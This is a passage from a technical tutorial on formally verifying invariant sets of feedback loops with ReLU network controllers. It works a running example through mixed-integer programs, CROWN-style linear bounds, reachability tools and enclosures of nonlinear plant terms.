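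The number of unstable neurons is the count that matters, and it depends on both the set S and the network. A smaller S gives tighter bounds on every neuron's input, so more neurons are stable. Computing tighter bounds for the same S also makes more neurons stable.

### Tightening the bounds before the search

Passing intervals or linear bounds through the layers gives l and u quickly. Optimization-based bound tightening takes longer because it solves two extra programs for each neuron, to maximize and minimize y subject to the constraints of all earlier layers. These programs can be exact, with binary variables, or relaxed.

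Suppose the running example had a second layer containing the neuron ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1.5). Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of z₁ and z₂, which are both [0, 1], so it bounds the neuron's input by −1.5 and 0.5 and classifies the neuron as unstable. The relaxed program also includes the constraints z₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and z₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, with the same x in both. Adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, so the input is at most −0.5, and the neuron is always off and needs no binary variable.

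In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) measured how much tighter bounds help. For a linear plant with four states and two inputs, they trained 100 deep controllers with six layers of ten neurons and 100 wide ones with a single layer of 60. For each controller, they sought the farthest the state can get in a random direction after four time steps, with a limit of one hour per problem. The table shows the results for the deep networks. The relaxation gap is the difference between the relaxed and true maximums, as a percentage of the true maximum. In the running example, it is 150 percent with the true bounds and 2,400 percent with the constant of 10.

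| Source of the bounds | Relaxation gap | Time for bounds | Time to solve | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 of 100 |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.4 s | 933 s | 73 of 100 |
| α-CROWN (CROWN with optimized slopes) | 8,302% | 65 s | 572 s | 82 of 100 |
| Relaxed programs, big-M | 5,016% | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 of 100 |
| Relaxed programs, four-part split | 3,134% | 85 s | 272 s | 96 of 100 |
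| Exact programs | 40% | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 of 100 |

For a single direction, the four-part split (explained below) takes the least total time, 357 seconds. But the bounds can be reused, so each further direction takes 272 seconds with the four-part split and about 6 with exact bounds. For four or more directions, exact bounds take less time overall. Their advantage may be larger than these figures suggest, because the solve times are averages over only the problems that every method solved, which leaves out the hardest ones.

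The wide networks were much easier. Every method solved all 100, taking 63 seconds on average with interval bounds and 8 seconds with exact bounds.

These times overstate how long an invariance check takes, because the check spans one step instead of four. A second experiment by Sosnin and Tsay gives a better estimate because it contains only one copy of the network. It measures how far the network's output can differ from that of the model predictive controller it imitates. Computing exact bounds for that copy took 5.5 seconds for the deep networks and 0.26 seconds for the wide ones. A facet program has the same network constraints plus a linear plant, so an exact check of a 60-neuron controller on a plant like this should take seconds per facet, although Sosnin and Tsay didn't time one.

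Some methods compromise between fast bounds and exact ones. One method tightens a single layer at a time, using only the bounds on that layer's input, so the computation grows linearly with depth. In the four-step experiment this took 1.7 seconds for the deep networks, but it solved only 76 of them, no more than plain intervals did. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) develops the same idea with a window that moves through the layers. A wider window gives tighter bounds but larger programs. Another method stops the exact programs after a fixed time and keeps the solver's current upper bound, which is valid though not the tightest. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn do this for some of their constants.

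The experiments give mixed evidence on whether deep or wide networks are easier to check. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn recommend deep, narrow networks, arguing that depth adds more expressive power than width for the same number of neurons. In Sosnin and Tsay's four-step problem, however, deep networks were far harder than wide ones with as many neurons. In their one-step comparison, 63 to 73 deep networks were solved but only 19 to 25 wide ones, though they attribute much of the solving effort there to encoding the model predictive controller. An invariance check contains no such controller, so the four-step result seems the better guide.

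### Stronger constraints for each neuron

The big-M encoding treats a neuron's input y as a single number and ignores the separate terms that add up to it. For example, suppose z = ReLU(a + b), where a and b each lie between −1 and 1. The input a + b lies between −2 and 2, so the relaxed encoding allows z up to (a + b + 2)/2. At a = 1 and b = −1, this bound is 1, but the true output is 0.

An extended formulation removes this error. It splits each input into a part for the on mode and a part for the off mode, a = a₁ + a₀ and b = b₁ + b₀. The on parts must lie between −δ and δ, and the off parts between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ. The output is z = a₁ + b₁, which must be at least 0, and a₀ + b₀ must be at most 0. At a = 1 and b = −1, both parts of a must be at their upper limits and both parts of b at their lower limits, so a₁ = δ and b₁ = −δ. Then z = 0 for every δ, so the relaxation is exact at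 this point.

The extended formulation needs extra variables and constraints for every input of every neuron. Sosnin and Tsay use a partition-based formulation that lies between big-M and the extended formulation. It sorts the inputs of a neuron into P groups, adds up each group, and splits only the sums. With P = 1 the relaxation is as loose as that of big-M, and with one group per input it is as tight as the extended formulation. The table lists their results for P = 4 under the four-part split. The four-part split took nine times as long to compute bounds as relaxed big-M did, but it solved ten more networks.

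No formulation of this kind would help the running example. Each of its neurons has a single input, so big-M already gives the tightest possible relaxation of each neuron alone. The error arises because the relaxation lets neuron 2 be half on regardless of neuron 1's state. Only branching or better bounds can remove it.

### Exact constraints for only some neurons

The running example needs a binary variable only for neuron 2, because the computed maximum for the facet x ≤ 1 is still the exact value, 0.5, when neuron 1 keeps its relaxed constraints. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) builds a solver on this observation. The solver first removes the neurons it can prove stable, then imposes exact constraints on a chosen subset of the unstable ones and leaves the others relaxed.

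A proof of invariance from such a partial encoding is as valid as one from the full encoding, because relaxing neurons only adds solutions. If none of the relaxed solutions is a violation, none of the true ones is. But a violation found in a partial encoding may rely on a relaxed neuron taking a value that its ReLU would not output, so we have to run the state through the real closed loop before calling it a witness.

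### When a network also defines the set

The same constraints can encode a sublevel set whose function V is itself a ReLU network. The solver maximizes V(x⁺) over all x in the box B with V(x) ≤ ρ, and a maximum below ρ shows that V stays below ρ after one step. The program encodes the controller once and V twice, at the current state x and at its successor x⁺. If the controller has N unstable neurons and each copy of V has m, the program has N + 2m binary variables. Another 2n maximizations, which need V only at x, check that x⁺ stays in B.

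*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses this arrangement to prove that V decreases. It divides the domain into boxes, leaving out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and solves one program per box. If V has squared terms in its output, the program becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program. The paper encodes the networks exactly but represents the nonlinear plants with affine bounds, so the computed maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum.

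Chung and Kousik provide some evidence that exactness is useful here. They train a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, use the sign of its output to mark the safe set, and retrain it wherever verification fails. An earlier procedure used a sound but incomplete check, so some failures were false and retraining on them shrank the set unnecessarily. After they added a complete check, the certified sets were more than three times as large on double-integrator benchmarks.

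### Comparing the network with a controller that tolerates errors

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn start from a model predictive controller that provably keeps the state within its limits when the input is disturbed by up to a known amount, so they do not have to choose a candidate set. If the network's output never differs from the baseline controller's by more than that amount, the difference can be treated as a disturbance that the baseline tolerates, and the guarantee also holds for the network on the whole region where the baseline works.

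The test case is a power converter with two states. The network has two hidden layers of 50 neurons and a clipping layer, and the baseline tolerates errors of up to 0.1. Solving a mixed-integer program shows that the network differs from the baseline by at most 0.073, which is within this tolerance and completes the proof.

The program has to encode the baseline as well as the network. The baseline's input is the solution of an optimization problem, and encoding the optimality conditions takes one binary variable for each inequality in that problem. The method can also reject a good controller, because a network that differs from the baseline by 0.2 at some state may still keep the state safe, perhaps by steering harder towards the equilibrium. If a plausible candidate set is available, checking it facet by facet is more direct, and gives no false failures when the set is a polytope and the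 plant is linear.

### Hybrid zonotopes

Another exact method computes the whole set of successors as a hybrid zonotope, then compares it with S. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has vectors whose coefficients must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy. Each choice of signs gives one polytope, so b two-valued coefficients can describe a union of up to 2^b polytopes.

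*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a hybrid zonotope can represent a ReLU network exactly. For a linear plant, *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) gives a formula for the exact set of successors. The formula accounts for the plant and the controller acting on the same state. Computing their contributions separately and adding them would lose this dependence. In the running example, 3x ranges from −3 to 3 and the controller's output from −2.5 to 2.5, so adding the ranges gives −5.5 to 5.5, while the true successors lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

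Checking whether the successors lie in S still takes one maximization per facet over the hybrid zonotope, and each maximization is still a mixed-integer program because of the two-valued coefficients. The description therefore helps little with a single yes-or-no check, but is more useful when we want the set itself. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) computes the exact set of states from which the loop reaches a given target, including for loops with clipped inputs. Using the outside of S as the target would give all the witnesses at once.

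### Enumerating the affine pieces

The most direct exact method lists the regions on which the network is affine and checks them one by one. On each region the closed loop is a single affine map, so checking each facet takes one linear program. The running example needs only two regions, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, because the other two activation patterns occur only at x = 0, if at all.

For networks with one hidden layer, the number of regions is far below 2^N when there are few states. Each neuron switches along a hyperplane, and N hyperplanes cut an n-dimensional space into at most

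1 + N + C(N, 2) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. Karg and Lucia's ten hidden neurons therefore produce at most 56 regions in the plane, although there are 1,024 patterns. For 60 neurons and four states, as in Sosnin and Tsay's wide networks, the limit is 523,686. A program could work through that many, but branch and bound found the exact output ranges of those networks in about a quarter of a second, because it discards large groups of regions together.

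*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) is an exact tool of this type for learned controllers. Vaisi and colleagues use the same principle to trace a barrier function from region to region. The invariance condition in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* also follows this principle, but it applies to the affine pieces of the barrier rather than those of the controller.

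Besides deciding whether S is invariant, enumeration finds exactly which states in S stay there for one step. On each region, these states form a polytope, and Chung and Kousik give its inequalities in closed form. In the variant with x⁺ = 1.1x, the states that stay in S run from about −0.91 to 0.91. This smaller set isn't invariant either, since 0.91 moves to 1, which is outside it. Removing the states that leave S therefore doesn't generally repair a candidate set if it is done only once.

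### Using the maxima to find another set

If a facet fails the check but its program is solved to optimality, the maximum still gives the exact distance that the successors reach in that direction. An iterative procedure can use these maxima to build a new candidate set. It starts with a polytope X of permitted states, computes the successors' maxima in a fixed list of directions, and keeps the part of X that lies within them. If all successors of the new set lie inside it, the set is invariant. Otherwise, the procedure repeats the step with the new set.

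For the system that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth, this procedure can turn the failed square into an invariant octagon. The square's successors satisfy |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1.27, and adding this constraint to the square cuts off its corners. The octagon's successors satisfy |x₁| ≤ 0.81, |x₂| ≤ 0.81 and |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1.27, so the octagon is invariant after one round.

With a neural controller, computing each maximum in this procedure means solving a mixed-integer program with only one copy of the network. Encoding k steps of the loop exactly requires k copies and k times as many binary variables, as in Karg and Lucia's six-step program.

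The procedure doesn't always find an invariant set. In the variant with x⁺ = 1.1x, the successors of [−1, 1] fill [−1.1, 1.1], and intersecting that interval with [−1, 1] gives [−1, 1] again. Every further round returns the same set, which isn't invariant.

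## Bounding the controller with linear relaxations

A mixed-integer solver may have to search an exponential number of parts to decide whether a facet passes. Bound propagation instead does a fixed amount of arithmetic to compute one upper bound on cᵀx⁺ over S. The facet cᵀx ≤ d passes if that bound is at most d, and is left undecided otherwise.

As in the mixed-integer programs, l and u are the bounds on a neuron's input y, z is the neuron's output, and v = π(x) is the plant's input.

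### Intervals

The simplest version keeps an interval for every quantity. Suppose y = Wz + b and each entry of z lies between known limits. An entry of y is largest when each entry of z is at its upper limit where its weight is positive and at its lower limit where its weight is negative. The opposite choice gives the smallest value. A ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which the next layer uses as an input interval.

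In the running example, adding the ranges of 3x and v gives an upper bound of 5.5 on x⁺, the same bound we saw when discussing hybrid zonotopes. This is far above the threshold of 1.

The interval for v is exact, so the whole error comes from the last addition. The term 3x reaches 3 only at x = 1, and v reaches 2.5 only at x = −1, but interval arithmetic adds the two as if one state could produce both. Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x in the formula until the end.

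### Two lines around an unstable neuron

Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. The idea is to trap the ReLU between two straight lines that are valid for every y from l to u:

αy ≤ z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends, 0 at y = l and u at y = u. The ReLU is convex, so it stays below this line in between. The lower line, αy, passes through the origin. It never exceeds the ReLU, because αy ≤ y for positive y and αy ≤ 0 for negative y.

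No other straight upper bound is tighter anywhere on the interval, so only the slope α of the lower bound has to be chosen. The lower bound is exact for negative y when α = 0 and for positive y when α = 1, and slopes in between are a compromise. As *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) points out, no single line can match the best convex lower bound, which is the ReLU itself.

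### The backward pass

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN to prove that small changes to an image can't change a classifier's answer. For a facet cᵀx ≤ d and a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bv, the same method works like this:

1. Write cᵀx⁺ as an expression in x and the outputs z of the last hidden layer. This step is exact, because the plant and the output layer only multiply and add.
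2. Look at the coefficient of each unstable neuron's z. If it is positive, replace z by the upper line. If it is negative, replace z by the lower line, since multiplying by a negative number turns a lower bound into an upper one.
3. The expression now contains the neurons' inputs y. Replace them by the weights and biases applied to the layer before, which is exact again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only x is left.

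Each replacement can only raise the expression, so the result is a linear function aᵀx + b that is at least cᵀx⁺ at every state in S. Its maximum over a box needs no solver. Set each xᵢ to its upper limit if aᵢ is positive and to its lower limit otherwise, which gives

aᵀm + |a₁|h₁ + … + |aₙ|hₙ + b,

where m is the centre of the box and hᵢ is half its width along xᵢ.

For the upper facet of the running example, step 1 gives

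x⁺ = 3x − 2.5z₁ + 2.5z₂.

The coefficient of z₁ is negative, so z₁ takes its lower line, αx. The coefficient of z₂ is positive, so z₂ takes its upper line. Its input is −x with bounds −1 and 1, which makes that line (1 − x)/2. Hence

x⁺ ≤ 3x − 2.5αx + 1.25(1 − x) = (1.75 − 2.5α)x + 1.25,

and the maximum over [−1, 1] is 1.25 + |1.75 − 2.5α|. With α = 0 the bound is 3.0, and with α = 1 it is 2.0. Both are well below 5.5 and still above the threshold.

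Constructing the lines requires l and u for every unstable neuron. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives these bounds exactly, because each neuron's input is a linear function of a state in a box. For later layers, CROWN treats each neuron's input as the final output and runs a backward pass from there. For the second-layer neuron ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1.5), CROWN adds the same two upper lines that the relaxed linear program used, so it also proves, without a solver, that the neuron is always off.

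These extra passes take most of the running time. For m layers of n neurons, the work grows as m²n³, because every layer starts its own pass through all the layers before it. Even so, Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The same pre-activation bounds can be used for every facet, so each additional facet needs only one more backward pass.

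### Choosing the slope

CROWN uses a fixed rule that sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. It picks the slope that leaves the smaller area between the lines. In the running example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the areas are equal, and the rule gives α = 1 and a bound of 2.0.

An older method, Fast-Lin, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with α = u/(u − l). Here α = 0.5, which gives a bound of 1.75. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN improved certified bounds by up to 26 percent over Fast-Lin, but in this example Fast-Lin gives the better bound. CROWN's rule is applied to each neuron separately and does not include the 3x that the plant adds.

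Since every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a program can search for the slope that gives the lowest one. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) do this by gradient descent, a method known as α-CROWN. Each round runs a backward pass, computes how the final bound changes with each slope, adjusts the slopes to lower it, and resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1. The bound remains sound even if the search stops early.

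In the example, the bound is lowest at α = 0.7, where the coefficient of x is zero and only the constant 1.25 remains. Gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.1, starting at α = 1, would move to 0.75 and then alternate between 0.5 and 0.75. Shrinking the step size at each iteration prevents this oscillation.

| Method | Bound on x⁺ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 5.5 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 3.0 | 1 |
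| Linear bounds, α = 1 (CROWN's rule) | 2.0 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 (parallel lines) | 1.75 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, best α = 0.7 | 1.25 | 1 |
| True maximum | 0.5 | 1 |

Every bound in the table is correct, and every one produces a false failure.

Optimizing the slopes for T rounds takes T full backward passes, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which applies α-CROWN to networks that encode data for transmission. Each facet also needs its own slopes. In the example, the upper facet uses only the lower line of neuron 1, and the lower facet uses only the lower line of neuron 2. In larger networks, the same neuron may need a steep line for one facet and a flat one for another.

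### Why no slope rescues the example

The best linear bound, 1.25, equals the value that the mixed-integer solver's linear relaxation returned before any branching. For fixed pre-activation bounds, optimized slopes can match the optimum of the linear program that constrains each neuron by z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and the upper line. Xu and colleagues credit this result to Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019). *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* showed that the slopes correspond to the program's dual variables, which are the multipliers on its constraints.

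With one hidden layer, the linear program and slope optimization give the same bound. In the linear program, x⁺ is largest when z₁ takes its smallest permitted value, max(0, x), which is the maximum of αx over α. With z₁ replaced by αx in the expression for x⁺, the linear program therefore computes the maximum over x of the minimum over α, while slope optimization computes the minimum over α of the maximum over x. These are equal because the expression is linear in x for fixed α and linear in α for fixed x, and both variables range over closed intervals.

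The solver's relaxed solution, with x = 0 and neuron 2 half on, also shows that no choice of slopes can give a bound below 1.25, because any bound that covers every relaxed point must cover this one.

The problem affects nearly the whole family of controllers with output weights −w and w. The interval is invariant for every w from 2 to 4, but the best linear bound there is w/2, which meets the threshold of 1 only at w = 2. With w = 3, the controller sends every state to 0 in a single step, yet the bound is 1.5. Choosing a smaller interval around 0 doesn't help, because on [−r, r] all the lines shrink in proportion and the bound is 1.25r against a threshold of r. Splitting the interval at 0 removes the error, because both neurons are then stable on each half.

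Two networks that apply the same inputs on the candidate set S can get different verdicts from the same checker, because the linear bound depends on how each network represents the controller. For example, the network v = 2.5 − 2.5·ReLU(x + 1) applies the same inputs on S as the original. Its only neuron is active throughout S, so the linear bound is exact and equals 0.5.

Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the linear program exactly for image classifiers, and found that this did little to close the gap between what the existing fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could refute. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this limit with stronger inequalities for individual neurons. Like the extended formulation, these inequalities can't help in the running example, because each neuron there has a single input. Treating the two neurons together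 would help. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x for every x, so adding the constraint z₁ − z₂ = x turns the facet expression into 0.5x.

α-CROWN can also do better than the linear program when the network has several hidden layers. The linear program takes l and u as given, but the slopes in the earlier passes affect l and u for later layers, and α-CROWN can optimize those slopes too. In Xu and colleagues' tests on a GPU, replacing linear programs with optimized slopes made complete verification about ten times faster.

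The advantage is less clear for small controllers. In Sosnin and Tsay's four-step problems with deep networks of 60 neurons, relaxed linear programs gave tighter bounds than α-CROWN in about a seventh of the time. A network that small offers little computation for a GPU to parallelize, so I would time both methods before assuming that α-CROWN is faster for a small controller.

### Keeping the plant and the controller together

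The backward pass in the example began at the successor x⁺. Bounding the controller's output v first and feeding the resulting range into the plant would give 5.5 again, even with a perfect verifier for the network. Intervals already found the tightest possible range for v, which is −2.5 to 2.5.

The joint pass succeeds because it adds the coefficients of x before it maximizes over S. The state x enters the expression directly through the plant with coefficient 3, through neuron 1 with −2.5α, and through neuron 2 with −1.25. Adding these coefficients lets the controller's pull towards 0 cancel the plant's push away from it. Bounding v first loses this cancellation because it maximizes over x in two separate steps.

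Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) based their method in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* on this observation. They run CROWN once on the controller to get upper and lower bounds on each plant input that are linear in the state. For each facet, they use the upper bound where the matching entry of cᵀB is positive and the lower bound where it is negative. They then add the plant term, cᵀAx, and maximize the sum over the states.

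If the set is a general polytope, the last maximization is a linear program with one variable per state dimension and no variables for neurons. This step can therefore use an octagon directly, although the neuron bounds still come from a simpler set that contains it.

With a single plant input, their method gives the same bound as a backward pass that starts at the facet and uses the same slopes. With several inputs, their bound can be looser. Suppose x⁺ = v₁ − v₂ and the network outputs ReLU(x) for both inputs, so x⁺ is always 0. Bounding the inputs separately gives x⁺ ≤ (1 + x)/2 − αx, and the maximum of the right-hand side on [−1, 1] is at least 0.5. A backward pass from the facet first adds the shared neuron's two coefficients, 1 and −1, which cancel, so its bound is exactly 0.

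Clipping layers can again make the bound ignore how the input depends on the state. Everett and colleagues recommend α = 0 for the two ReLUs that enforce an actuator's limits, so that the relaxed input never exceeds them. In the running example with limits of ±2, the clipped input is 2 − b, where b = ReLU(4 − a) and a = ReLU(v + 2), so the facet expression is 3x + 2 − b. Bounding this expression from above requires a lower line for b. With slope 0 that line is b ≥ 0, which leaves 3x + 2, an expression that no longer depends on the network. The resulting bound is 5, while the true largest successor is 1.

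With slope 1 the line is b ≥ 4 − a, which leaves 3x − 2 + a. The input of a lies between −0.5 and 4.5, so the upper line for a is 0.9(v + 2.5), and the expression becomes 3x + 0.25 + 0.9v. Bounding v in terms of x as before gives a bound of 1.375 with the best slope for neuron 1. This relaxation allows inputs above 2 at some states, which the recommendation prevents, but it is much tighter for this facet. Both bounds are valid, so a checker can compute both and keep the smaller one.

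### Closed-loop bounds in 2021

Everett and colleagues tested their method, Reach-LP, on a double integrator with two states and a ReLU controller with two hidden layers of five neurons. They bounded the states reachable over five steps and compared the area of the computed set with the area of the smallest box around simulated states. An excess of 34 in the table means the computed set has 35 times the area of that box. Reach-SDP is an earlier tool that uses semidefinite programming, a slower kind of convex optimization that gives tighter bounds.

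| Method | Network and plant | Starting set | Time | Excess area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN on the controller only | separate | whole | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Intervals guided by simulation | separate | split adaptively | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | together | whole | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP | together | 16 parts | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | together | whole | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | together | 16 parts | 670 s | 12 |

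Comparing the first and third rows isolates the effect of the joint treatment, because both use CROWN on the same network. Treating the plant and controller jointly made the final set about 400 times smaller in area and took no extra time. An invariance check takes only one step, so a better guide is the reduction per step, which is a factor of about 3.3 if spread evenly over the five steps.

Reach-LP's linear bounds were looser than Reach-SDP's on the whole starting set, but they were so much faster to compute that splitting the set gave tighter bounds in less time. With 16 parts, Reach-LP was about six times tighter than unsplit Reach-SDP and 160 times faster. Everett and colleagues report a 4,000-times speed-up without splitting, but the running times they print give about 2,500.

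Part of the speed comes from the closed-form maximum. On the double integrator, an LP solver took 0.229 seconds to compute the bounds, while the formula took 0.017 seconds to compute the same ones. On a quadrotor with six states, the LP solver took 2.375 seconds and the formula took 0.110 seconds. The method also handled a space station model with 270 states and three inputs in about 25 seconds.

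In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), the conference paper that came before this study, Everett, Habibi and How tested whether a double integrator with a trained controller would avoid a forbidden region and end in a goal region after five steps. Reach-LP without splitting could not prove this, but Reach-LP with 16 parts and both versions of Reach-SDP could, so the first result was a false failure. They also timed both methods on networks with one to ten hidden layers. Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds on every network, while Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds for ten layers.

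### Tools in 2026

Users of α,β-CROWN no longer have to derive closed-loop formulas by hand. In Li and colleagues' tutorial, the user writes the plant and controller as one PyTorch function. The tool breaks this function into a graph of elementary operations and runs the backward pass over the whole graph. When several paths lead back to the same quantity, as they do at x, it adds their coefficients before continuing. A backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

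α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with a Python library called auto_LiRPA. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents an alternative in C++ that offers interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN. Luna adds the facets' matrix C to the network as a final linear layer, so each backward pass starts at the facets, as it should for an invariance check.

Luna also keeps the tightest l and u found so far for each neuron and uses them in every later round. The search optimizes only the final bound, so adjusting the slopes in earlier layers may loosen a neuron's l or u, which can make more neurons unstable.

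LeCates and Wu compared the two programs on 11 benchmark sets from the 2025 neural network verification competition, with 20 rounds of slope optimization each. Without a GPU, Luna's average bounds were tighter on five sets, equal on four and slightly looser on two. One set, cersyve, comes from control. Its 12 problems use networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

| Results on cersyve | Luna | auto_LiRPA |
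|---|---|---|
| Average width of the bounds | 4.27 | 4.38 |
| Time on a processor | 1.23 s | 6.77 s |
| Time with a GPU | 3.79 s | 13.08 s |

Start-up probably accounts for most of auto_LiRPA's running time on a CPU. In a separate test, it took about 4.8 seconds, compared with 0.5 for Luna. Both programs were slower on the GPU machines, so a GPU doesn't seem to help with a single pass over a controller of this size. The widths of their bounds differ by less than 3 percent, but we can't tell from them how many false failures either program would produce, because LeCates and Wu don't compare the bounds with the true ranges.

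Luna supports fewer operations than α,β-CROWN. It can add, subtract and multiply by fixed matrices, which is enough for a linear plant. α,β-CROWN also has linear bounds for sines, products of two variables and many other functions, so it can handle nonlinear plants in the same pass.

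## Adding nonlinear, uncertain and sampled plant dynamics

Real plants have nonlinear terms such as sines and products, are subject to disturbances, and keep moving between samples. Each of these adds an error to the check. Some of the errors belong in the facet conditions, and others only in the comparison with the unsafe states. From here on, u again denotes the plant's input, not an upper bound.

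### Plants that keep the mixed-integer check exact

The mixed-integer check is exact when linear constraints, with or without binary variables, describe the plant precisely. A linear plant needs no binary variables. Linear plants include those governed by a linear differential equation whose input stays constant between samples, because the next sampled state is then an exact linear function of the current state and the input.

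*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) gives exact constraints for several other kinds of plant. For a piecewise affine plant, exactly one binary variable μᵢ equals 1, as in *ShardNet*, but each piece i also gets its own copy of the state and the input. The inequalities Fᵢx + Gᵢu ≤ hᵢ that define piece i become Fᵢxᵢ + Gᵢuᵢ ≤ μᵢhᵢ, and the copies must add up to the true state and input. If μᵢ = 0, the copies for piece i must be zero because the piece is bounded. This formulation needs more variables but no large constant.

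Linear complementarity systems contain pairs of non-negative quantities, at least one of which is always zero, such as the gap between a robot's foot and the ground and the force between them. One binary variable per pair selects which quantity must be zero. The constraints also need an upper limit for each quantity, which Chen and colleagues say is hard to choose in general. Gurobi can avoid these limits by branching on the pair directly. Mixed logical dynamical systems, in which some states or inputs are on-off switches, are already defined by mixed-integer constraints.

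The plant can also be modeled as a ReLU network. In *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) use a network that maps the state and input to the successor state. They look for controlled invariant sets, but the same encoding works for a given controller. The facet program then contains both networks, with one binary variable for each unstable neuron, and its result is exact for the network model.

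A finite list of mixed-integer linear constraints cannot exactly describe a sine, a cube or a product of two continuous variables. For these, we need an enclosure, a relaxation of the plant that contains every true successor and some false ones.

### An exact controller with an enclosed plant

Adding a cubic term to the running example gives

x⁺ = 3x − 0.8x³ + u, with u = −2.5x on S = [−1, 1].

The closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.8x³. The largest value of x⁺ on S is 0.3, at x = −1, and by symmetry the smallest is −0.3. So S is invariant, and both facets have a margin of 0.7.

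The simplest enclosure bounds x³ by the constants −1 and 1. Since −x³ is then at most 1, the facet expression is at most 0.5x + 0.8, which reaches 1.3 at x = 1. This is a false failure, even though the mixed-integer constraints reproduce the controller exactly. The solver's maximum combines x = 1 with x³ = −1, which is impossible, and the true successor of 1 is −0.3. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) calls such a point a spurious counterexample. Searching through more activation patterns can't remove it, because the error comes from the bounds on x³.

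A sloping line does much better. On S,

−x³ ≤ −0.75x + 0.25,

because the right side minus the left side equals (x + 1)(x − 0.5)², which is never negative there. The facet expression is now at most 0.5x + 0.8(−0.75x + 0.25) = 0.2 − 0.1x. Its maximum is 0.3, at x = −1, which is the exact answer.

The table shows what happens if linear bounds also replace the exact controller. The second bound comes from the treatment of products below.

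| Upper bound used for −x³ | Bound on x⁺, controller exact | Bound on x⁺, controller relaxed with best slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.05 |
| (1 − x)/2 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| −0.75x + 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.45 |

Every bound in the last column exceeds 1. They would still exceed 1 with an exact description of the cube, because at x = 0, where the cube is zero, the relaxed controller alone allows a successor of 1.25.

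### Tangents, secants and products

The shape of a smooth function of one variable determines which lines are valid bounds. Li and colleagues explain that the sine is concave between 0 and π, so the secant joining the ends of an interval there lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. Between −π and 0 the sine is convex, so the secant lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. On an interval with both concave and convex parts, both bounds are suitably chosen tangents. The line −0.75x + 0.25 is a bound of this kind for −x³. It is tangent to the curve at x = 0.5 and meets it again at x = −1, the end of the interval.

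Products need bounds in two variables. If x lies between lₓ and uₓ, and y between l_y and u_y, the four McCormick inequalities are

xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y,

xy ≥ u_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓu_y,

xy ≤ l_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓl_y,

xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓu_y.

Each inequality follows from multiplying two quantities of known sign. For example, expanding (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives the first. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the widths of the two ranges, so halving both ranges divides the error by four.

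A mixed-integer program can include all four inequalities. A backward pass needs one lower bound and one upper bound, each of which can be any weighted average of the two available. The choice of weights can determine whether S is certified. For example, x³ can be written as x·s, where s = x² lies between 0 and 1. The lower bounds are then xs ≥ −s and xs ≥ x + s − 1. The first alone gives −x³ ≤ s ≤ 1, which leads to 1.3 again. The average of the two is xs ≥ (x − 1)/2, which gives 0.5 and certifies S.

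### Piecewise-linear enclosures

A mixed-integer solver can use bounds made of several line segments, which follow a curve more closely than one line. OVERT, the method of Sidrane and colleagues, constructs them automatically:

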